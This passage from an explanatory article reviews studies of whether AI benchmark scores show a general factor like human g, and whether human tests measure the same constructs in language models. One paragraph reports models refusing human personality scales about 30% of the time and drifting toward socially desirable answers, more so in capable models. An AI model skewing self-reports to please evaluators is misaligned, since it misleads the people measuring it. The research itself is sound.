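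The reasoning factor is also fragile. Two closely related OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored more than three standard deviations above the average on reasoning, and no other model scored much above one.

Those two models account for almost 80% of the variation in the reasoning scores, so the factor mostly reflects how they differed from the other 27. Burnell and colleagues warned that the sample was small and the fit poor. Their three-factor model scored 0.70 on a common fit index, where 1 is perfect and psychologists usually want at least 0.95.

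Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. In March 2024 they downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many models there are slight variations on others, so the sample contained fewer independent models than its size suggested. They used a clustering method to remove near-duplicates, dropped models that had since disappeared from the site, and then removed models that had similar names and equal numbers of parameters, which left 591. Two larger samples selected with looser rules gave much the same results.

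The researchers assembled 12 tests from existing benchmarks, three for each of four broad abilities in CHC theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects such as law or medicine. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with an average of 0.73.

The four broad abilities did not appear, however. When Ilić and Gignac fitted a model with a general factor above the four, it produced negative variances, which are impossible. They then tried parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it captures more variance than factors from random data of the same size. Only one factor met this criterion, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, and so did a two-factor model. The model they accepted has a general factor behind all 12 tests, a weaker factor shared by the knowledge and reading tests, and three extra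 links between pairs of very similar tests. They chose it after looking at the data, so it still needs to be confirmed in a new sample.

In this model, the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. A composite of algebra and statistics questions had the highest loading, 0.96. AI systems with more parameters tended to have higher scores on the general factor (a correlation of 0.54), with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters.

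The general factor may look stronger in machines than in people only because the tests differed. The 12 tests given to the models had a median reliability of 0.97, partly because a model can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of the subtests in a standard IQ battery at 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. The models' tests were also all verbal or mathematical, and the verbal subtests of that IQ battery correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, more than human tests in general do. With Spearman's correction for measurement error, a correlation of 0.575 between verbal subtests rises to about 0.74, while the models' 0.73 rises only to 0.75, so the gap almost disappears. The IQ battery's manual gives a higher reliability of 0.88, which would put the human figure at 0.65 and leave a considerably smaller gap.

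Ilić and Gignac did not conclude that language models have general intelligence. They had no spatial tests, and they left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement. They cite a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed after IBM's Watson beat two *Jeopardy!* champions: experts should design a unique set of IQ tests for computers. In the harder version, the programmers could not add anything to help the machine once they knew the tests. Public benchmarks are a weak substitute because developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident.

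### Newer models and harder tests

More recent studies use harder benchmarks and find an equally strong pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models' scores on ten established benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance.

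Every benchmark had a high loading on the general factor. GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, had the highest at 0.94, followed by two coding benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard academic questions, had the lowest at 0.77. The ten loadings imply an average correlation of about 0.75 between benchmarks, very close to what Ilić and Gignac found with older models and easier tests. The benchmarks are also more varied than theirs, and include competition mathematics, command-line work and simulated customer service, in which the model has to use tools over many steps.

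*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a later snapshot of the same leaderboard, from July 2026, with 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, so one model can appear several times. The main analysis covers only the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. The first factor became even more dominant when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, so repeated entries did not create it.

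The research organisation Epoch AI has compared benchmarks from many sources. It used rank correlations, which compare the order of the models and ignore the gaps between their scores, because scores bunch together as they approach a benchmark's maximum. The median correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. Similar tests correlate more strongly, as they do in people, but a model's rank in mathematics still predicts its rank in coding fairly well.

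Individual correlations in such a matrix can be unreliable, because some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. With five models and no real relationship, a rank correlation of 0.7 or higher would still occur about 12% of the time. A sample that small can also hide a real relationship. Krakauer, who also found a positive manifold, reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding benchmark and a hard knowledge benchmark, and he too included pairs with as few as five models in common. The median over many pairs is more reliable than any single correlation.

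How strongly benchmark scores correlate depends on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and that models so far apart in time will rank in a similar order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which are closer in ability, so other benchmarks may rank them differently. Likewise, testing children and adults together would produce higher correlations than testing adults alone.

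### One factor, three or eight?

The studies find that benchmark scores correlate positively and, on average, strongly, but they differ on how many factors to extract from those correlations. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 60 models on 44 tasks, reports the most factors. Its eight include general language understanding, long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning.

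| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | How the researchers chose the number of factors | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Hull method | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | Parallel analysis, then model fit | 1 general, 1 smaller |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Not reported | Kaiser's rule and an 85% threshold | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | About 0.75, from the loadings | Parallel analysis | 1 |
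| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 (ranks) | Parallel analysis | 1 |

Burnell and colleagues estimated 351 correlations from 29 models. With a sample that small, an observed correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value between about 0.24 and 0.77, so clusters of tests can appear or vanish by chance. With 591 models, the range for an observed correlation of 0.73 is only about 0.69 to 0.77, though even that assumes the models are independent of one another.

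Three of the 27 tasks in the 2023 study measured how well a model predicts ordinary text, and together with the grammar test they made up most of the language-modelling factor. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, correlated negatively with scores on that factor (−0.50) and positively with scores on the reasoning factor (0.44). A battery that includes such tasks is likely to show a separate factor for them. The newer batteries leave them out because users care whether a model can answer questions or write programs, not how well it predicts the next word of a web page. A single factor in those batteries is therefore partly a result of which tests were chosen.

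Researchers use different rules to decide how many factors to keep. Several rely on a factor's eigenvalue, the amount of variance it captures, where each test contributes one unit. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. This threshold is demanding with ten tests, where it equals 10% of the total variance, but much less so with 44 tests, where it equals only 2.3%. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds a benchmark computed from random data. In Zhu's data, the first factor passed easily (9.53 against a benchmark of 1.79) and the second did not (0.91 against 1.57). The Hull method, which Burnell and colleagues used, selects the number of factors that best balances a close fit with having few factors.

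A threshold for total variance explained can give a different number of factors on the same data. Maimon and colleagues wanted their factors to explain 85% of the variance. Zhu's first component explains 79.4% and the second another 7.6%, so that threshold would require two components where parallel analysis keeps one. All of these rules can be wrong. Ilić and Gignac cite research in which parallel analysis got the number of factors wrong about a quarter of the time.

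Maimon and colleagues also assumed that their factors were uncorrelated. This makes the factors easier to interpret, but it rules out a general factor above them because there are no correlations left for it to explain, so their eight factors are not evidence against a general factor. Maimon and colleagues do not present eight as the only correct number, although the same factors reappeared when they removed 30% of the models at random.

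A single score can miss useful information even when the analysis keeps only one factor. Zhu tested this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting the models' scores on it from the other 11. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or the use of tools, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement was small but statistically reliable with linear prediction methods, and it also appeared for most of the other benchmarks. With decision-tree methods, which were less accurate overall, the average predicted better than the three factors. A general score therefore predicts well, but two models with the same score can still have different strengths.

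### Tests with pictures

Gignac and Szodorai's definition requires correlations across modalities, but these studies hardly test for them because their batteries consist almost entirely of text. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because including it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66.

Some evidence suggests that images would make a difference. Among ten models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested, scores on a picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic test of fluid reasoning, had a correlation of 0.09 with average scores on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, since the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.68. But in people, such tests are among the best measures of *g*, so a general factor in AI systems that did not extend to them would be considerably less general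 than the human one.

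## What produces the general factor in AI scores?

Psychologists have argued for a century about what produces *g* in people, partly because nobody can look up how a brain came to work as it does. Many AI developers, however, publish a model's number of parameters, amount of training text and release date, so researchers can check whether any of these accounts for the general factor in AI scores. For example, if two benchmarks still correlate among models of equal size, model size can't be the only reason they correlate.

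Besides size and release date, the general factor could come from shared training data, developers improving everything at once, or a real common ability. More than one of these explanations may be right. For example, larger models could do better on every test because their size gives them more of that common ability.

### Model size

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and the computation spent on training it. Researchers normally fit a separate law to each model family, a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for a law that would cover many families at once. They took 77 models from 21 families and applied PCA to their scores on common benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics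 and programming. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together about 97%. They then related each model's position on a component, $S_m$, to its training computation, $C_m$:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

Each model family $f$ has its own $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$. Because of the logarithm, every tenfold increase in computation within a family adds the same amount to $S_m$. Families differ only in how much ability a given amount of computation produces.

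Within a model family, computation accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the first component, even in families trained mainly on code or on many languages. Such a high figure is not surprising, because most families come in only three to five sizes and almost any steady rise through so few points looks like a straight line. Still, the result is decent evidence that scale raises the general factor, since a developer changes little else within a family. Ruan and colleagues also used the components to predict performance on harder tasks. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps.

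In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns makes the stronger claim that the dominant factor is only a stand-in for model size, and that Ilić and Gignac mistook it for an ability. Kearns analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of short problems such as spotting sarcasm or keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64.

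To separate size from ability, Kearns built a "structured capabilities" model. It takes an ordinary factor model and makes each ability of model $j$ depend on the number of parameters, $n_j$:

$$f_j = w \log n_j + \varepsilon_j$$

The weight $w$ expresses how fast the ability grows with size, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the part that size does not explain. Size therefore affects scores only through the abilities. The last step replaces straight lines with S-shaped curves, because scores flatten out near chance and near 100%. Kearns transforms each score $b$, on a task where guessing earns $c$, into

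$$\log \frac{b - c}{1 - b}$$

With four answer options, for example, a score of 62.5% is halfway between guessing and perfection and becomes 0.

Kearns fitted four versions, each with five factors. The RMSEA values in the table measure error. Psychologists usually accept values up to 0.10 and call those up to 0.06 excellent.

| Version | RMSEA | Largest factors, as shares of the variance that tasks have in common |
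|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, without size | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Raw scores, with size | 0.089 | Not reported |
| Transformed scores, without size | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed scores, with size | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns compares the top row with the bottom one and concludes that including size shows the dominant factor is illusory. But those rows also differ in whether the scores were transformed, and the third row shows that transforming them breaks up the dominant factor whether or not size is in the model. The 72% factor therefore seems to come partly from fitting straight lines to curves. The three factors that replace it all rise with size, so they presumably correlate with one another, and a higher-order general factor could still account for those correlations.

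Including size made the fit slightly worse by RMSEA. It improved the Akaike information criterion from 222,038 to 218,743 on the transformed scores. This criterion balances fit against the number of parameters in the statistical model, and lower is better. The improvement means an AI model's size helps predict its scores, which was already known from scaling laws.

Kearns also tested prediction. For each of the 19 tasks, the procedure estimates every model's abilities from the other 18, uses the lowest 80% of the task's scores to learn how those abilities relate to it, and then predicts the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for the principal components of Ruan and colleagues. The structured model had the lower error on 12 tasks, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task about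 working out timetables. Without that task, the errors were 0.89 and 0.99.

Size alone did much worse than either, with an error of 3.56. Scores on other tasks evidently carry a lot of information that size does not, which is evidence against the argument that the general factor is only size. The correlations between tasks are also evidence against it. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in each task. If size were the only link between tasks, even two tasks at the top of that range would correlate at only about 0.52, but the average over all pairs was 0.64. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every task, the average correlation only fell to 0.48. However, parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, since a model can learn from more text without getting bigger. Removing the effect of training computation instead might have lowered the correlations further.

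### Release date

A wide range of release dates raises the correlations between benchmarks. Krakauer estimated the size of this effect using complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88. He then fitted a straight-line trend over time to each benchmark and kept only the amount by which each model beat or missed the trend. The first component's share fell to 77%, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.71, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive.

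Release date therefore inflates the general factor but does not create it. Removing the trend over time may overcorrect, because part of that trend comes from developers learning to build more able models.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor rose and then fell. He analysed each period separately, using four of the benchmarks and leaving out graduate-level science. The last column, calculated from the eigenvalues he reports, gives a threshold for the first component's share of variance. If the scores were randomly reshuffled, the share would exceed this threshold only 5% of the time.

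| Period | Models | First component | Exceeded by chance 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 64% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | Cannot be calculated |

He attributes the fall to specialisation, as some developers began to build models that reason at length before answering and others relied on tools or new architectures. The fall would also resemble Spearman's law of diminishing returns, the finding that test scores correlate less strongly among more able people.

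The 64% that Krakauer observed for the last period is close to what chance would produce. Once the averages are subtracted, four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so the first component must capture at least a third of the variance even if the tests have nothing in common. With random scores for four models on four tests, it would capture about 60% on average. Krakauer concedes in an appendix that he cannot test this period and that its second factor is only descriptive.

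The earlier drop, from 92% to 80%, is based on eight models in the first period and seven in the second. The average correlation in the second period was 0.73, and with seven models a single correlation of that size has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.96. Scores were also getting closer to the maximum, which leaves less variation for benchmarks to share. Zhu's data from July 2026, a larger sample, show no sign that the fall continued. Their average correlation was well above the 0.52 that 64% on four benchmarks implies.

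### Does the general factor hide trade-offs?

Krakauer also claims that the general factor suppresses specialised abilities. After subtracting the first component from the scores on five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as a sign that, apart from the general factor, improving one of a model's abilities weakens another.

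The arithmetic produces that result by itself. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, between 0.44 and 0.46, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average from its five scores. What is left must then add up to roughly zero for every model, and numbers that add up to zero can't all rise together. If there are $K$ remainders with equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\bar r$, the variance of their sum is zero:

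$$K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)\,\bar r\,\sigma^2 = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \bar r = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

For five tests this gives −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer reports. Random numbers treated the same way would give the same average. For four tests the forced average is −0.33, so it is also unsurprising that four of the six pairs in his smaller battery were negative in both periods he compared.

Individual pairs can still be informative when their correlations differ from the forced average. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science kept a correlation of 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming kept one of 0.53. This could reflect a real difference between hard reasoning and routine execution, but these correlations concern only the remaining 10% of the variance in 19 models. Evidence of a trade-off would be much clearer if training a model on one ability made it worse at another.

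### Shared data and preparation for tests

Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, mostly from the internet, and Krakauer lists this among the possible sources of the positive manifold. Shared text can contribute indirectly, by determining which skills a model picks up together. It can't produce correlations directly, because they depend on differences between models, and text that every model was trained on doesn't make them differ. The ADeLe Team, who develop a method for rating what test questions demand, make the same point about abilities in *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*. An ability that nearly all models have, or nearly none, explains no variance, so factor analysis will not find it. Among current models, writing grammatical English is one such ability.

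Many models on public leaderboards also descend from the same base model, which different developers trained further. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* treats the base model as a common cause of all the scores and adjusts for it. A few latent abilities remain after the adjustment, and they appear to influence one another. That would fit mutualism better than a single common cause, although the influence is inferred from scores rather than tested by experiment.

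Models also differ in how much their training resembled the test. Training a model on many multiple-choice questions, even if none come from the test itself, would raise its scores on many benchmarks at once. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that such preparation may explain why some model families seem better than others. They adjust for it by giving every model the same extra training on material relevant to the test. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' listing of the study, old and new models then follow the same scaling law on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. Newer models may therefore score higher partly because they were better prepared for tests.

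If unequal preparation produced the general factor, preparing all models equally would weaken it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. For each benchmark, they trained a separate copy of every model on that benchmark's practice material and then tested the copy on the benchmark. The first component's share of the variance rose instead, from 70% to 86% across all models and from 74% to 93% within a single family, Qwen. On average, two benchmarks put a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before the extra training and about 88% afterwards.

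Unequal preparation thus seems to obscure the general factor more than produce it. The factor that emerged tracked the computation used in the models' original training. It was also closely related to skill at predicting the next piece of a text, which this training develops directly. Models without instruction tuning ranked nearly the same by how well they predicted recent articles and forum posts before the extra training as by their benchmark scores after it.

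This is probably the best evidence that models share a common ability, at least for learning text-based tasks. However, the sample favoured this result because its models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and scale will dominate any comparison across a 200-fold range. Zhang and colleagues also measured what models can do after training for a test, whereas leaderboards evaluate them as released.

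### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Developers might also produce a general factor by working on many abilities at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only improve performance by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce almost the same table of scores.

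Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated the missing scores from similar cases. The first component captured about half of the variance and gave positive weight to every benchmark that contributed much to it. A second component, which was borderline in a parallel analysis, gave high weight to tasks such as operating a computer and negative weight to understanding video and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

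Anthropic had concentrated on coding and agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI counts this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is weak, as Epoch AI admits, and it concerns only the variation in scores that the general factor leaves unexplained. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries seems more telling, because a company that could improve all abilities at once would have less need of it. But training on such material might still improve a model's abilities in other areas.

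The deep world corresponds to Spearman's view that *g* is a common capacity. The contingent world has no close counterpart among the four explanations of *g* in people, because its common cause lies outside the test-taker. It is like a group of schools with unequal budgets. Richer schools can afford better teaching in both music and mathematics, so results in the two subjects correlate across schools even if learning one doesn't help with the other.

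The remaining explanations also have plausible equivalents in machines. Thomson's theory would apply if every benchmark drew on a large sample of small skills learned from text. Process overlap would apply if following instructions and keeping track of a long document limited performance on all kinds of tasks. Mutualism would require that learning to program, for example, helps a model learn mathematics.

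In the contingent world, the general factor should be weaker wherever developers invest unevenly. Work as an agent is a likely place to look, but the results conflict:

- *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) tested eight models on 54 benchmarks using the same harness, which is the software around a model during a test, such as its tools, memory and prompts. The first component captured 73.7% of the variance, about as much as on ordinary tests. It fell to 67.1% when the analysis included other harnesses.
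- *Messier* (2026) found a first component of 54.8% in one analysis of agent benchmarks. In another, which used models' ranks, it found only 25.0 to 33.5% and concluded that the rankings do not reduce to a single order. The broadest version of that analysis covered 169 models but admitted benchmarks with very few of them, and gaps on that scale can weaken correlations, depending on how researchers fill them.

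Accurate predictions of AI models' scores don't show that the models have one underlying ability either. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks, with 77% of the table empty, and found that two numbers per model largely determine its scores. Scores on five benchmarks were enough to predict a model's other published scores to within about four points. If a developer had consistent priorities, its models' scores would be predictable in this way whether or not the models had one underlying ability.

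### Training one ability at a time

Researchers can copy an AI model, train the copy on a single ability, and compare it with the original on everything else, an experiment that would be impossible with people. If the general factor had a purely deep cause, all scores would rise together, whereas only the trained ability would improve if the cause were purely contingent.

Several studies have trained models on mathematics and tested whether their other abilities changed. Some use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a reward for correct answers strengthens whatever led to them. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared the two methods. Models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning also improved on other reasoning tasks and on tasks that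 involve little reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning often made models worse at the low-reasoning tasks. The study found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word choices at only a few relevant points, while fine-tuning also changed many unrelated to the task, and suggests that this explains the difference.

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) broke performance down into finer skills and found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a balanced mix of them, whereas supervised fine-tuning raised a few and pushed others below their starting level. Even with reinforcement learning, the gains outside mathematics were limited. Preserving the other abilities is useful, but in a deep world they would also improve.

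Some abilities also benefit more than others from training in other domains. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained models in six domains and measured the effect of each on the others. Models improved considerably at mathematics, programming and science after training in other domains, but they improved at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables mainly when trained on them directly. Within mathematics and programming, scores rose most readily on the easier tests.

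The study's explanation is that models had already learned a lot of mathematics, programming and science from their original training text, and that almost any reinforcement learning helps them use it. If so, some of this transfer may come from a model learning to work through problems carefully, which helps wherever it already has the knowledge, rather than from one ability strengthening another. That would be closer to process overlap than to mutualism, and it would explain why domains with less material in the original training gained so little.

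Researchers have not settled how far the benefits spread. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) calls the question "actively debated" and argues that the seemingly contradictory findings can be reconciled. It reports results for two models from different developers trained on 48,000 mathematics problems, and for another version of one of them trained with 5,000 programming problems added. The models were tested on mathematics, programming, knowledge, planning and general abilities.

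The experiments so far fit neither world in its pure form, since training in one domain helps some others but not all, and the wrong kind of training does harm. They also test only a short period of extra training on a finished model. The original training is far longer, and increasing its scale seems to raise nearly every score together. The strength of the general factor may therefore depend on how developers divide their budgets. If they spent less on making the original training larger and more on training for particular jobs, models could keep improving while their scores became less correlated.

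## Do human ability tests measure the same thing in AI systems?

A general factor in AI scores describes how AI systems differ from one another. Most definitions of AGI instead compare machines with people, and researchers often do this by giving both the same test. A model that scores 80% on an exam where the average student scores 70% has more of the ability being tested than that student only if the exam measures the same ability in both.

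*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that gives psychological tests to language models. It describes the problem of construct equivalence, which is whether an ability or trait means the same thing for a model as for a person. Psychometricians can partly test this with methods they developed to check whether tests are fair to different groups of people.

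### The levels of measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the condition that test-takers of equal ability have the same expected scores whichever group they belong to. To check it, researchers start from a simple model of the score on test $i$:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\xi$ is the test-taker's ability. The intercept $\alpha_i$ is the expected score of someone with zero ability, where zero is usually set at one group's average. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how many marks each extra unit of ability adds, and $\varepsilon_i$ is error. Researchers estimate these quantities separately in each group and then test, one level at a time, whether they are equal across groups. Each level in the table also requires everything above it.

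| Level | What must be equal in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The factors, and which tests load on them | Whether abilities divide up in the same way |
| Metric | The loadings | How strongly ability is related to other things, such as job performance |
| Scalar | The intercepts | The groups' average ability |
| Strict | The error variances | The spread and reliability of the groups' raw scores |

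When loadings differ between people and machines, the same gain in marks reflects different gains in ability. Suppose one unit of ability adds 10 marks for people but 5 for machines. A 10-mark gain then reflects one unit of ability for a person and two for a machine.

Intercepts matter most for any claim that a machine has reached the human level. When the loadings are equal, the gap between the average scores of machines (M) and people (P) on a test is

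$$(\alpha_M - \alpha_P) + \lambda\,(\xi_M - \xi_P)$$

Only the second term is about ability. The first is an advantage or disadvantage that machines have on that particular test.

Imagine a knowledge test and a puzzle test, and suppose that people and machines have exactly the same average ability, which we set at zero. Average scores then equal the intercepts. People's intercepts are 50 on both tests, while the machines' are 90 on the knowledge test and 20 on the puzzle test. A battery of three such knowledge tests and one puzzle test gives these averages:

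$$\text{machines: } \frac{3 \times 90 + 20}{4} = 72.5 \qquad \text{people: } 50$$

With one knowledge test and three puzzle tests, the machines average 37.5 and people still average 50. The machines average higher than people whenever more than three sevenths of the tests (about 43%) are knowledge tests. Which group ranks higher therefore depends on the choice of tests, although their abilities are equal by construction.

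Comparing the average scores of people and machines could be misleading even if both showed a strong general factor with identical loadings. Correlations between tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because they don't depend on the tests' averages.

### Personality questionnaires

Some of the most detailed checks of invariance between people and language models concern personality. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 two questionnaires about the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. Respondents rate their agreement with statements about themselves on a five-point scale. Some statements are reversed, so an outgoing person should agree with one statement about extraversion and disagree with its opposite. The models tended to agree with both. Sühr and colleagues measured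 this tendency as a gap in points between ordinary and reversed statements, which averaged close to zero among about a million people, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models.

For the second questionnaire, each model answered as 100 different fictional characters, which created enough variation for a factor analysis. People's answers to this questionnaire form five clear groups of statements, one for each trait, but no model's answers formed these groups. The researchers then tried confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a structure specified in advance fits the data. One such structure, with three subscales for each trait, scored 0.90 for people and between 0.39 and 0.61 for the models on a common fit index, where the usual minimum is 0.95. Because the models failed at the configural level, the researchers had no basis for comparing loadings or intercepts.

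GPT-4's answers nevertheless had a reliability coefficient of 0.92, higher than the 0.87 for people. A researcher who looked only at reliability would have concluded that the questionnaire worked well.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* with a single questionnaire statement, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, the statement had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in their answers. When GPT-4 took the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, and the trait explained 6%. These 100 runs came from one model and differed only by chance, so they are a poor substitute for 100 test-takers. The researchers acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable.

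*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises studies that found other problems. Major models refused to answer about 30% of the time on standard human scales. Their answers also shifted towards the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as the questions accumulated, and the shift was larger in more capable models.

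The personality studies are not evidence about ability. Unlike a mathematics problem, which has the same correct answer for everyone, a statement about one's own inventiveness has no correct answer. Sühr and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the models' habit of agreeing might come from training on people's ratings of their replies. However, the studies do show that reliable scores are not evidence of invariance.

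### Do people and models find the same questions hard?

Because ability tests have correct answers, researchers can compare the difficulty of individual questions. In item response theory (IRT), if a test is invariant across two groups, its questions have the same order of difficulty for both, even when one group is much more able than the other.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compared 18 open models with students on 549 questions from American school tests and 504 from Cambridge exams for learners of English. For each question, it correlated the probability a model assigned to the correct answer with the proportion of students who chose that answer. The correlations were highest on the easiest set of Cambridge questions, from 0.32 to 0.56, and most of the others were weaker. In a second analysis, based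 on item response theory (IRT), some models were more confident on the history questions that nine- and ten-year-olds found harder.

The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people. The larger ones usually chose the correct answer and gave little weight to the wrong answers that tempted students. Säuberli and colleagues had adjusted each model's overall confidence to match the students as closely as possible, so these results are a best case for similarity between the models and students. However, they measured confidence, and a model can be less confident on one question than another and still get both right.

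*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used right and wrong answers instead. It treated 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, as a class of students and used a simple form of IRT to estimate how difficult each question was for that class. It then compared these estimates with the questions' difficulty for real students.

| Exam | Questions | Rank correlation with difficulty for people | Of the third hardest for people, share that over 90% of models solved |
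|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 32.2% |

The low correlation for the medical exam is partly a ceiling effect, which makes it weaker evidence against invariance. For three quarters of the medical questions, more than 90% of the models answered correctly, so the questions varied too little in difficulty to allow a strong correlation. A group of excellent doctors might produce a low correlation for the same reason. The SAT mathematics result has a similar problem, since over half of its questions were that easy for the models. The models also rarely failed questions that people found easy. Depending on the exam, most of the models got between 0% and 1.3% of the easiest third wrong.

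Other studies have found anything from weak to strong agreement. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Park and colleagues in which difficulty estimates from 65 models correlated at 0.35 with estimates from people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a rank correlation of 0.87 for GPT-3.5, although the model's difficulty estimates were far off in absolute terms.

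Zhou and colleagues also showed that the order of difficulty can depend on the prompt. They gave models 15 problems on subtracting fractions that 536 schoolchildren had taken. When Gemini 3.0 Flash predicted a typical pupil's answers, the rank correlation with real difficulty was 0.24. They then described each imaginary pupil's skills, for example that the pupil could subtract simple fractions but could not borrow from a whole number. The correlation rose to 0.86, and to 0.90 when the mix of skills matched that of the real class. The model could therefore reproduce children's difficulties when told what they didn't know, which is useful for trying out new exam questions but doesn't show that the model itself has the same difficulties.

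### Equal ability, unequal chance of success

A fairer comparison must separate a question's difficulty for one group from that group's overall ability. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance on a single question, where test-takers from different groups have unequal chances of answering correctly despite having equal ability. For example, a mathematics question in complicated English may be harder for people still learning the language than for fluent speakers who are equally good at mathematics. Researchers can also look for DIF between languages when models take translated tests.

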